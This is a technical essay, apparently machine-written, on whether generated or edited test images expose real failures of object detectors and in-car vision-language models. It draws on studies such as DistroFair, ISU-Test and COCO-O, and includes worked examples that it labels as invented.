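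The models might have missed the inserted objects because they looked artificial. To check, the researchers ran a separate detector, D-FINE-X, on 51,118 edited images from the front camera. It found the inserted object in 99.3% of them. A detection counted only if its class was correct, its confidence and IoU were both at least 0.5, and D-FINE-X had found no such object in the original image. The rate was lowest, at just under 96%, for the most distant pedestrians in one of the two datasets.

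This shows that the objects were recognisable, but a driving model might still react to flaws that don't affect D-FINE-X. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore added a control with no pasted objects. They took 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They left the images unchanged but altered the speed reported to the model, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. They tested three models that use only the current image, because a sequence of images could have contradicted the false speed.

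| Time to collision | Safe plans |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1 second | 0% |
| 1.5 seconds | at most 1% |
| 2 seconds | 23–29% |

The models mostly failed even with unedited images, so editing artefacts can't be the only reason they failed. This result is better evidence than a realism rating because it comes from repeating the test without the artefacts. A detector has no speed setting to change, so the street team would need real photographs for an equivalent test.

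The team can copy the independent check more easily, but should apply it to every object that the detector would be wrong to miss. If a pasted crowd makes the team's detector miss the traffic light, a second detector should look for the light in the same picture. If the second detector finds it, the edit probably hasn't hidden or damaged it. If both detectors miss it, a person has to look at the picture, because the light may be hidden or the scene may just be hard. Automatically discarding every picture on which the second detector fails would remove some of the best tests along with the faulty ones.

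Theodoridis and colleagues also checked by hand whether inserted objects wrongly covered real ones or were hidden with nothing in front of them. They found no such errors in 100 randomly chosen views from one dataset, so the error rate for that dataset is below 3% with 95% confidence. A similar check would take the street team an hour or two.

### Neuron coverage and failures

Some testers choose images that raise coverage because they expect tests with higher coverage to find more failures. Much of the research on this question concerns neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate above a chosen threshold. A variant called neuron boundary coverage uses each neuron's highest and lowest outputs on the training images as limits and counts how many of them the tests go beyond. This is similar to testing outside an observed range, but the ranges are of neuron outputs instead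 of scene properties.

In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tried both measures and a third on YOLOv3, a 2018 detector. They altered images from CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, in two ways. Ordinary alterations included changing brightness and contrast, flipping, scaling and cropping. Adversarial alterations added a pattern calculated to make the detector report many false boxes.

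The researchers counted an altered image as a failure when the detector's mAP on it was at most 60% of the mAP on the original image, or at most 30% in a stricter version. In some runs, they kept a failure only if the altered image also had higher coverage than the original. They then retrained the detector with the failures from each run and measured how much it improved.

| Failures used for retraining | Coverage had to rise? | Gain on clean images | Gain on adversarial images |
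|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alterations | yes | 26.3% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary alterations | no | 25.9% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial alterations | yes | 26.4% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial alterations | no | 27.2% | 67.2% |

Requiring higher coverage did not clearly make the failures more useful for retraining. The experiment did not measure how many failures each test found. The coverage requirement can only reduce the number of failures collected, so the detector may have had fewer images to learn from.

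The scores before retraining bear more directly on whether coverage tracks failures. Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured both mAP and neuron coverage on three versions of the test images:

| Test images | mAP | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 64.8% |
| Corrupted, such as by noise or blur | 25.3 | 63.7% |
| Adversarial | 28.7 | 69.3% |

The detector did much worse on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, yet neuron coverage was slightly lower on the corrupted images. Coverage was highest on the adversarial images, which were not the hardest for the detector. Three image sets and one detector are too few to show whether coverage predicts failures in general, but here it was a poor guide to where the detector failed.

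Earlier studies of image classifiers reached similar conclusions. Pavlitskaya and colleagues cite one that found no correlation between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural images the network misclassified. In another, taking neuron coverage into account led to fewer useful tests.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that higher coverage need not mean more failures. A test set made up entirely of unusual cases may cause many failures while covering little of what a network normally does, and a broad set of ordinary cases may cover a lot without causing any. Kim and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of judging a coverage measure by whether it rises on adversarial images.

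They focus on NLC, a newer measure based on the spread of neuron outputs, and show that it can fall when a tester adds images. If a neuron's outputs for two images are +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding images with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes every failure the smaller one found. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any image that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the images. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.4%.

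*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and concluded that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation remains "insufficiently explored". Of the papers on generating tests, 36 reported how many failing tests they produced, but only eight examined what coverage guidance itself contributed.

None of this rules out a link between failures and coverage of scene factors. Blurring a photograph can change which neurons respond without changing the count, orientation or class of any object. To test for a link, the street team could draw a few hundred sets of 80 images from a large labelled pool, measure each set's pair coverage, and check whether sets with higher coverage contain more failures.

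### Failures per test, distinct failures and cost

The answer also depends on whether the team counts total failures or failures per test. In DistroFair's comparison, out-of-range insertions produced 1,029 images with exclusion errors and in-range insertions produced 182, a ratio of 5.7. The out-of-range group contained more than twice as many images, so it had only 2.3 times as many failures per test.

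Out-of-range testing still has the advantage of producing more images. When Rajan and colleagues repeated the in-range insertions, the later rounds produced far fewer images or repeated earlier ones. Out-of-range edits can keep adding objects until the picture is full. A team with spare computing time could therefore keep finding failures with out-of-range edits after it had run out of in-range ones.

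Many of those failures may have the same cause, however. If a detector barely detects a distant traffic light, it may miss the light after almost any edit, and ten failing images would then show one weakness. The survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues lists nine papers on test generation that measured how varied the failures were, and only three that counted the original images behind them. The street team could count the photographs in which at least one edit causes a failure, then group those failures by the type and size of the object the detector lost. Forty failing images from 30 photographs are probably more informative than 100 from five.

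Cost matters too, and generating images is only part of it, because someone has to check whether each reported failure is real. Suppose generating an image takes g seconds, a share f of the images fail, checking a failure takes r seconds, and a share v of the reported failures are real. The average time per real failure is

(g/f + r)/v.

Finding one reported failure takes 62 seconds out of range and 143 seconds in range, given DistroFair's 7.7 seconds per image and its exclusion rates. If a person then spends a minute checking each failure, the totals are 122 and 203 seconds. But if 90% of the in-range failures are real and only 50% of the out-of-range ones are, finding a real failure takes about 225 seconds in range and 243 out of range, so out-of-range testing is no longer faster. With these rates and times, out-of-range testing finds real failures faster only if its reported failures are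 at least 60% as likely to be real as those from in-range testing.

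## Do the failures recur in real images that the test set lacks?

Whether out-of-range testing is worth the effort depends on how many of the reported failures are real, and generated images alone can't show that. Suppose the street team makes 1,000 pictures of crowds and its detector fails on 500 of them. The seams around the pasted people might have caused all 500 failures. Even if every failure is real, they might all be examples of one mistake, while the detector makes ten others in use that the pictures didn't reveal.

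### Recurrence and discovery

The team therefore needs two further quantities:

- The recurrence rate is the share of generated failures that also occur in matched real scenes, meaning real images with about the same number, orientations, sizes and classes of objects.
- The discovery rate is the share of deployment failures missed by the narrow test set that the generated tests found.

These measures correspond to precision and recall, but they count failures instead of objects. To measure recurrence, the team could restage 50 of the failing pictures with volunteers on the crossing. If the detector repeats its mistake in 30 of the 50 real scenes, the recurrence rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%.

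Discovery is harder to measure because the team has to know what went wrong in deployment. A generated picture never shows exactly the same scene as the camera, so the team has to compare kinds of failure, such as missing a traffic light next to a crowd. Suppose reviewers find 40 failures in a month of footage that are of kinds that never occurred on the 300 photographs. If 10 of those failures are of kinds that had already occurred on the generated pictures, the discovery rate is 25%.

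Either rate can be high while the other is low. If a tool only adds one person beside a traffic light, the failures it produces might nearly always recur in real images but account for very few of the camera's mistakes. A tool that makes thousands of random collages might eventually produce every kind of mistake, along with many that never happen in real scenes.

A recurrence rate also needs a baseline. If the detector fails on 60% of all real crowds, about 60% of the failures will recur even if the generated pictures have no predictive value. The team should therefore also restage some pictures that the detector passed. If it fails on only 10% of the real versions of those, the generated pictures are a good guide to which crowds are difficult.

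### DistroFair's edited pictures and real photographs

For each picture in which DistroFair had inserted objects, Rajan and colleagues looked for an unedited photograph with the same number of objects in each of the seven classes that the tool inserts. If several matched, they chose one at random. They then measured how accurately each service recognised those classes in the two images.

| Service | COCO, real | COCO, edited | Cityscapes, real | Cityscapes, edited |
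|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.180 | 0.290 | 0.132 | 0.358 |
| Microsoft | 0.182 | 0.284 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Amazon | 0.584 | 0.736 | 0.602 | 0.635 |

Accuracy was higher on the edited pictures than on the real photographs in all six comparisons. Rajan and colleagues say this is because DistroFair leaves the people and cars it pastes in plain view, while those in real photographs often hide one another.

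The services did no worse on the edited pictures than on real ones with the same contents, which suggests that pasting doesn't make pictures generally unreadable. This weakens the claim that editing alone causes the errors. Rajan and colleagues conclude that their edits don't harm accuracy, but the comparison can't establish that, because its accuracy figures include the inserted class, which DistroFair's main error counts leave out.

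The two measures can diverge, as an invented example shows. A service finds two of the four cars in a photograph. DistroFair pastes in four people, all in plain view. The service now finds all four people but only one car, or five of the eight objects (63%). In a real photograph of four cars and four people, several of them partly hidden, it finds four of the eight (50%). Accuracy is higher on the edited picture, even though the edit made the service miss a car it had found before.

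The result also suggests that real crowds are harder for detectors than pasted ones. A detector that finds twelve people pasted side by side may fail when six of them stand behind the other six. The street team should put little trust in a good score on pasted crowds and expect a low discovery rate for failures that occur when people hide one another.

Hidden objects may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Rajan and colleagues matched the number of objects but not their sizes, and a real street photograph with ten cars probably includes some that are far away and look small. Pasted cars may be larger on average, and so easier to find.

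The matching photographs came from the same samples of COCO and Cityscapes as the photographs that DistroFair edited, so the counts in the compared pictures already appeared somewhere in the dataset. For example, an edited picture of six people might be out of range for a cluster of quiet streets but match a photograph from a cluster of busy ones. A picture with more people than any photograph in the sample could not have a match, so the comparison excludes the most extreme tests. It also compares average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether any particular failure recurred.

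### Rebuilding simulated scenes in a real car

A more direct check is to build the generated scene in the real world. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, did this for a tool called ISU-Test. They tested vision-language models rather than object detectors. These models take an image and a text prompt and reply in text, and here they answered questions about the inside of a car, such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt and which way a baby seat was facing.

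ISU-Test describes each scene as a list of settings, including the driver's height, the lighting and the position of a suitcase. It renders the scene from 3D models, scores the system's answers, then creates new scenes by combining and altering those that caused the most errors. One tested system, a lightweight BMW prototype called ISU-Flash, gave at least one wrong answer on 62% of the scenes that this search produced and on 30% of random scenes.

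The researchers then drew 53 scenes at random from ISU-Flash's passing and failing tests and recreated them in a real vehicle. Three people played the driver, and a doll played the baby. The work took up to six hours. Three annotators who had not helped develop the tool compared each photograph with its rendered original and accepted all 53, by majority vote, as showing the same scene. ISU-Flash processed each image three times, and the researchers took its most common answer to each question.

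For 89% of the answers, ISU-Flash was either right about both the rendered and the real image or wrong about both. Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely carry over to real cars. But the 89% doesn't measure how often failures recur, because most of the agreement could come from questions that ISU-Flash answered correctly both times.

Suppose ISU-Flash gave wrong answers to 6% of the questions about rendered images and 6% of those about real ones, and the two sets of errors were independent. It would be right both times on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the questions and wrong both times on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%. The agreement would still be 89%, but only 6% of the errors on rendered images would recur on real ones. An error rate of 6% is plausible because, with 12 questions per scene, it would put at least one error in about half the scenes, which is between the failure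 rates of 30% and 62%.

The errors were probably related, since some questions are hard in any image. A suitcase behind the front seats, for example, is partly hidden in both the rendered and the real car. The recurrence rate is the share of answers wrong in simulation that were also wrong in the real car. The researchers sorted every answer into the four cases needed to calculate this rate, but their summary figure is the agreement.

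Rendered and real images gave different results in only 2% of cases for the driver's emotion and gender and the presence of a phone. ISU-Flash had more trouble when a driver in a black shirt was wearing a seat belt. Sorokin and Friedl suggest that the black belt was easy to overlook in the simulation because it blended into the shirt. A failure of that kind would be a fault of the rendering.

The researchers used style transfer, which changes colours and textures but is meant to keep the contents, to make the rendered images look more like photographs. This raised the agreement slightly, by 2.6%. Newer image generators produced more photographic results, but in preliminary trials they sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint. The researchers did not use these generators because the altered pictures no longer showed the scene that the tool had specified.

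The street team could also restage its crowds, much as Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs and walkers in a car park. It can ask twelve people to stand on a crossing, but it would still have to simulate a lorry braking suddenly or a child running into the road. Restaging also shows only whether failures recur in real images. It starts from scenes that the tool has already produced, so it can't reveal what the tool has missed.

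### Benchmarks of unfamiliar photographs

To find out what a tool has missed, the team needs real images collected independently of it. Several benchmarks contain real images that differ from a detector's training data. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 6,782 images from the internet, labelled for COCO's 80 classes, in six groups: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. The researchers chose not to generate the images, partly because artefacts would make them less natural and changes of pose and shape are hard to synthesise.

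The standard version of Faster R-CNN, a detector design from 2015, scored 37.4 mAP on COCO but averaged 16.4 over the six new groups. It scored 25.1 on bad weather, the mildest change, and 9.8 on sketches. Detectors with almost the same score on COCO could differ greatly on the new images. Deformable DETR scored 44.5 on COCO and 18.5 on COCO-O, while a version of RetinaNet with a newer feature extractor scored 44.6 and 25.2.

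These results are strong evidence that a detector with a good test score can still fail on many real images of an unfamiliar kind. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar numbers of objects. COCO-O averages 3.9 labelled objects per image, about half of COCO's average, and its tattoo group averages only 1.6. So most COCO-O images are probably well inside COCO's range of counts, and the detectors fail on them because the objects look different.

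The researchers also left familiar difficulties mixed in with the changes of style, including tiny objects, unusual poses, poor light and objects that hide one another. Snow, for example, may cover half a bicycle. If a detector does badly on a snowy street full of people, the score doesn't show whether the snow, the crowd or the size of the people caused the errors.

To answer the street team's question, someone would have to re-sort the images by count, size and orientation. The comparison should be between images of the same style, such as foggy streets with six to ten people and foggy streets with one to five. Counts and sizes are easy to calculate from the boxes, but orientation would need new labels. The groups would also be small. If 2% of the 961 bad-weather images contained six or more people, there would be only 19 such images.

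A larger benchmark such as *COUNTS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) would make this more practical. It has more than 222,000 images and 1,196,000 labelled boxes across 14 natural changes of conditions, and the differences between its training and test data are controlled. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that large models and extensive pretraining help a great deal on familiar data, but that detectors still have significant weaknesses on unfamiliar data. If 2% of the images contained six or more people, the team would have over 4,400 of them, though it would still have to sort them itself.

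Re-sorting shows which real scenes are difficult, but it doesn't help evaluate a test generator until someone compares the generator's failures with those on real scenes. The detector's training data also matters. Mao and colleagues found that detectors pretrained on very large collections did best on COCO-O, but they warn that those collections may have included similar images. Similarly, a team might count a photograph of a crowd as outside the range of its test set even though the detector has trained on thousands like it.

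### Retraining as indirect evidence

Some researchers instead train the detector on the generated failures. If its score on real images then rises, the failures presumably had something in common with real ones. MetaOD's developers reported a small gain of this kind. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) is more informative because its experiment includes several controls.

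Their method changes the appearance of an object in a photograph but keeps its pose. One network separates the object's shape from its appearance and divides the object into parts. The method gives each part a new appearance code

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are the codes of the same part in n real objects of the same class. The weights α are never negative and add up to 1, so the new object is always a blend of real ones. A cow can take its colouring from several other cows but can't become a pattern that no cow has. The method then adjusts the weights over ten steps to make the detector fail.

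This worked very well as an attack. YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, scored 81.2 mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on a set of COCO training images. Changing the appearance of one object per image reduced this to 62.4, and changing the appearance and position of two objects reduced it to 46.5. In a separate check, people still accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real ones.

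Shetty and colleagues then continued training the detector with and without edited images and tested it on real photographs. One test set, UnRel, contains photographs of objects in unusual relationships and settings.

| Further training with | COCO | PASCAL VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Edits with no blending rule | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| The most misleading real object pasted in | 46.2 | 66.8 | 39.2 |
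| Blended edits to one object's appearance | 46.6 | 67.0 | 39.6 |
| Blended edits to two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and blended edits to two objects | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

The second row shows that edits with a high failure rate are not always useful for training. Without the blending rule, the method could still make the detector fail, but the objects often looked unrealistic, and training on them lowered all three scores, while training on blended edits raised them. With two objects per image and four rounds of attack and retraining, the gain on UnRel was 2.0 points, about twice the gain on the other sets. This larger gain fits the idea that the edits exposed weaknesses that also affect detection in unusual real photographs.

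The results with AutoAugment make this evidence less convincing. AutoAugment applies general changes, such as shifts in colour or geometry, to whole images without looking for the detector's failures, yet it produced almost the same gains as the four rounds of attacks. The detector may have benefited mainly from seeing more varied images rather than from seeing edited objects that resembled its real failures. The edits probably contributed something, because combining the two methods did better than AutoAugment alone, but only by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

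Shetty and colleagues also have some evidence from real objects that doesn't depend on retraining. People rated how typical 250 real and 250 edited objects looked, from 1 (very unusual) to 5 (very typical). Most edited objects scored between 2 and 3. The detector recognised over 70% of the real objects rated 5 but only 35% to 40% of those rated between 1 and 3, so unusual-looking real objects are evidently hard for it too. But some of these may have been rated low because they were blurred or partly hidden, and the figure for unusual objects is based on few examples, since most real objects scored 4 or 5.

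The edits change an object's appearance or position but not its class or the number of objects, so none of this concerns object count. The street team could adapt the method by training one copy of its detector on pasted crowds and another on the same number of in-range pasted pictures, then testing both on real crowds. If the copy trained on crowds does better, it learned something from them that the in-range pictures did not provide. If neither improves, the failures could still be real, because more training may not help a detector find a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels.

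### Withholding real crowds

A team can measure recurrence and discovery together if it already has real images of the missing scenes and hides them from the people who generate the tests. DistroFair's comparison had real photographs but no withheld range, and ISU-Test's had rebuilt scenes but no independent collection. The experiment needs a large labelled dataset in which many photographs show six to ten people:

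1. Put the photographs with at most five people in a narrow test set. Withhold those with six to ten, and set aside any with more.
2. Check that the detector did not train on any of these photographs.
3. Let the generator use only the narrow set, including for cutting out people and adjusting its settings.
4. Generate scenes with six to ten people, in the same proportions as the withheld photographs.
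5. Fix the generator, the confidence threshold and the scoring rules, then run the detector on all three sets.

Suppose the detector has these recall figures for people. They are invented, as no one measured them.

| Images | Recall |
|---|---|
| Real, one to five people | 0.80 |
| Generated, six to ten people | 0.72 |
| Real and withheld, six to ten people | 0.60 |

Tests on generated crowds correctly show that the detector does worse on crowds, but they understate how much worse. Recall falls by 0.08 on generated crowds and by 0.20 on real ones. A team that requires a recall of at least 0.70 would approve the detector based on the generated crowds, even though the detector misses 40% of the people in real crowds.

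The team might read these figures as a discovery rate of 0.08/0.20, or 40%. That would be a mistake, because the detector may miss different people in the two sets. The team should look at the people it missed and sort them by the likely reason. Here is one invented breakdown that fits the recall figures:

| Missed, per 100 people | Real, one to five | Generated, six to ten | Withheld, six to ten |
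|---|---|---|---|
| Small or distant | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Partly hidden | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| Large and in plain view | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 28 | 40 |

The detector misses 20 more people per 100 in the real crowds, and 16 of those are partly hidden by others. In the generated crowds it misses eight more per 100, but six of those are large people in plain view, whom it seldom misses in real crowds. Visible seams or odd lighting may well cause those six misses.

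If we count only the increases that the two kinds of crowd share, there are four extra misses: one among small people, one among partly hidden people and two among people in plain view. The recurrence rate is then about 4/8, or 50%. The discovery rate is about 4/20, or 20%, so the generated tests have found half as much of the real problem as the recall figures suggested. Both rates are rough upper limits, because two misses in the same row may still have different causes.

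The experiment should also include control pictures made by cutting a person out and pasting them back. If recall on these were 0.76, editing alone would account for about half of the 0.08 drop on generated crowds.

Photographers step back to fit a large group into the frame, so each person in a real crowd photo appears smaller than in a quieter scene. This doesn't matter for testing whether generated tests predict real failures, because the smaller people are part of the real difficulty. To learn whether the number of people itself causes failures, the team would have to compare people of similar height in pixels.

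Hofmeijer and colleagues describe two studies that used synthetic test data. In one, researchers used generative models to make test data for under-represented groups and for changes expected in deployment, and got better estimates of performance than limited real test data gave. In the other, researchers tested object detectors on simulations instead of real images and reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests. Both results are encouraging for estimating average performance. But as in the invented breakdown, a simulation can predict that scores will fall without showing why.

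### Uncertainty and deployment frequency

The team may make several generated pictures from one photograph, and the results for those pictures will tend to be similar. Suppose it makes five pictures from each of 200 photographs, 1,000 in all. If the correlation between pictures from the same photograph is ρ, they carry about as much information as

1,000/(1 + (5 − 1)ρ)

independent pictures. For ρ = 0.5, that is 333. An error bar calculated as if there were 1,000 independent pictures would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

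The team can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole photographs. It draws 200 of the original photographs at random, allowing repeats, takes every generated picture that came from each one, and recalculates the recall. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the recall values gives a confidence interval. If the same photographs also supply the in-range figure, the team should draw both sets of results together. If many of the withheld images show the same street, it should resample them by camera or video clip.

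If recall on the generated images exceeds recall on the withheld images by 0.12, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.18, the generated crowds are clearly too easy. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.26, the experiment is too small to tell whether they are.

Recall on the withheld crowds also depends on their size. Suppose the people in the withheld photographs divide equally among the three rows below, while the street camera mostly records smaller groups.

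| People in the scene | Recall | Share of people, withheld set | Share of people, street camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.68 | 1/3 | 70% |
| 7 or 8 | 0.60 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 9 or 10 | 0.52 | 1/3 | 10% |
| Weighted recall | | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The team should give the generated results the same weights before comparing them. For the discovery rate, it should weight each kind of failure by how often it would happen in front of the camera, which the team can estimate only from a fair sample of footage. But frequency doesn't measure harm. If only 5% of the people the camera sees are in these larger groups, the fall from 0.80 to 0.65 lowers overall recall by less than one percentage point, even though the people affected may be a class of schoolchildren.

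### Repeating the experiment for size, orientation and class

A generator that does badly on crowds may do well on another scene factor, so the team needs a separate experiment for each. For size, the team could withhold every photograph containing a person less than 40 pixels tall and have the generator place people farther away. This would remove most wide views of streets, so the remaining photographs would be a poor source of backgrounds. The team could keep some wide views by choosing ones where the distant part of the street is empty.

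To test orientation, the team could withhold photographs of people lying down. Few datasets record whether people are lying down, so someone would have to search for these photographs and might not find enough. To estimate a recall of about 0.60 to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the team would need about 370 people, each from a different photograph. To test class, the team could withhold photographs of wheelchair users. If the detector has no separate class for them, the team would check whether it still labels them "person".

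The team could then withhold combinations, such as buses seen from behind, while keeping other views of buses and rear views of other vehicles. This would test whether generated pictures of the missing combinations produce the same results as photographs of them.

Even a successful experiment applies most directly to the generator, detector and range that the team tested. In the invented results, the real drop in recall was 2.5 times the generated one, but it would be unsafe to multiply every later drop by 2.5. In a crowd of forty, many more people hide one another, and from a camera mounted high above the street, fewer do. The street team can run only a very small check with its own photographs. It could withhold the six that show four people and generate scenes of four from the rest, but with only 24 people in the withheld set, the check would reveal only a large error by the generator.
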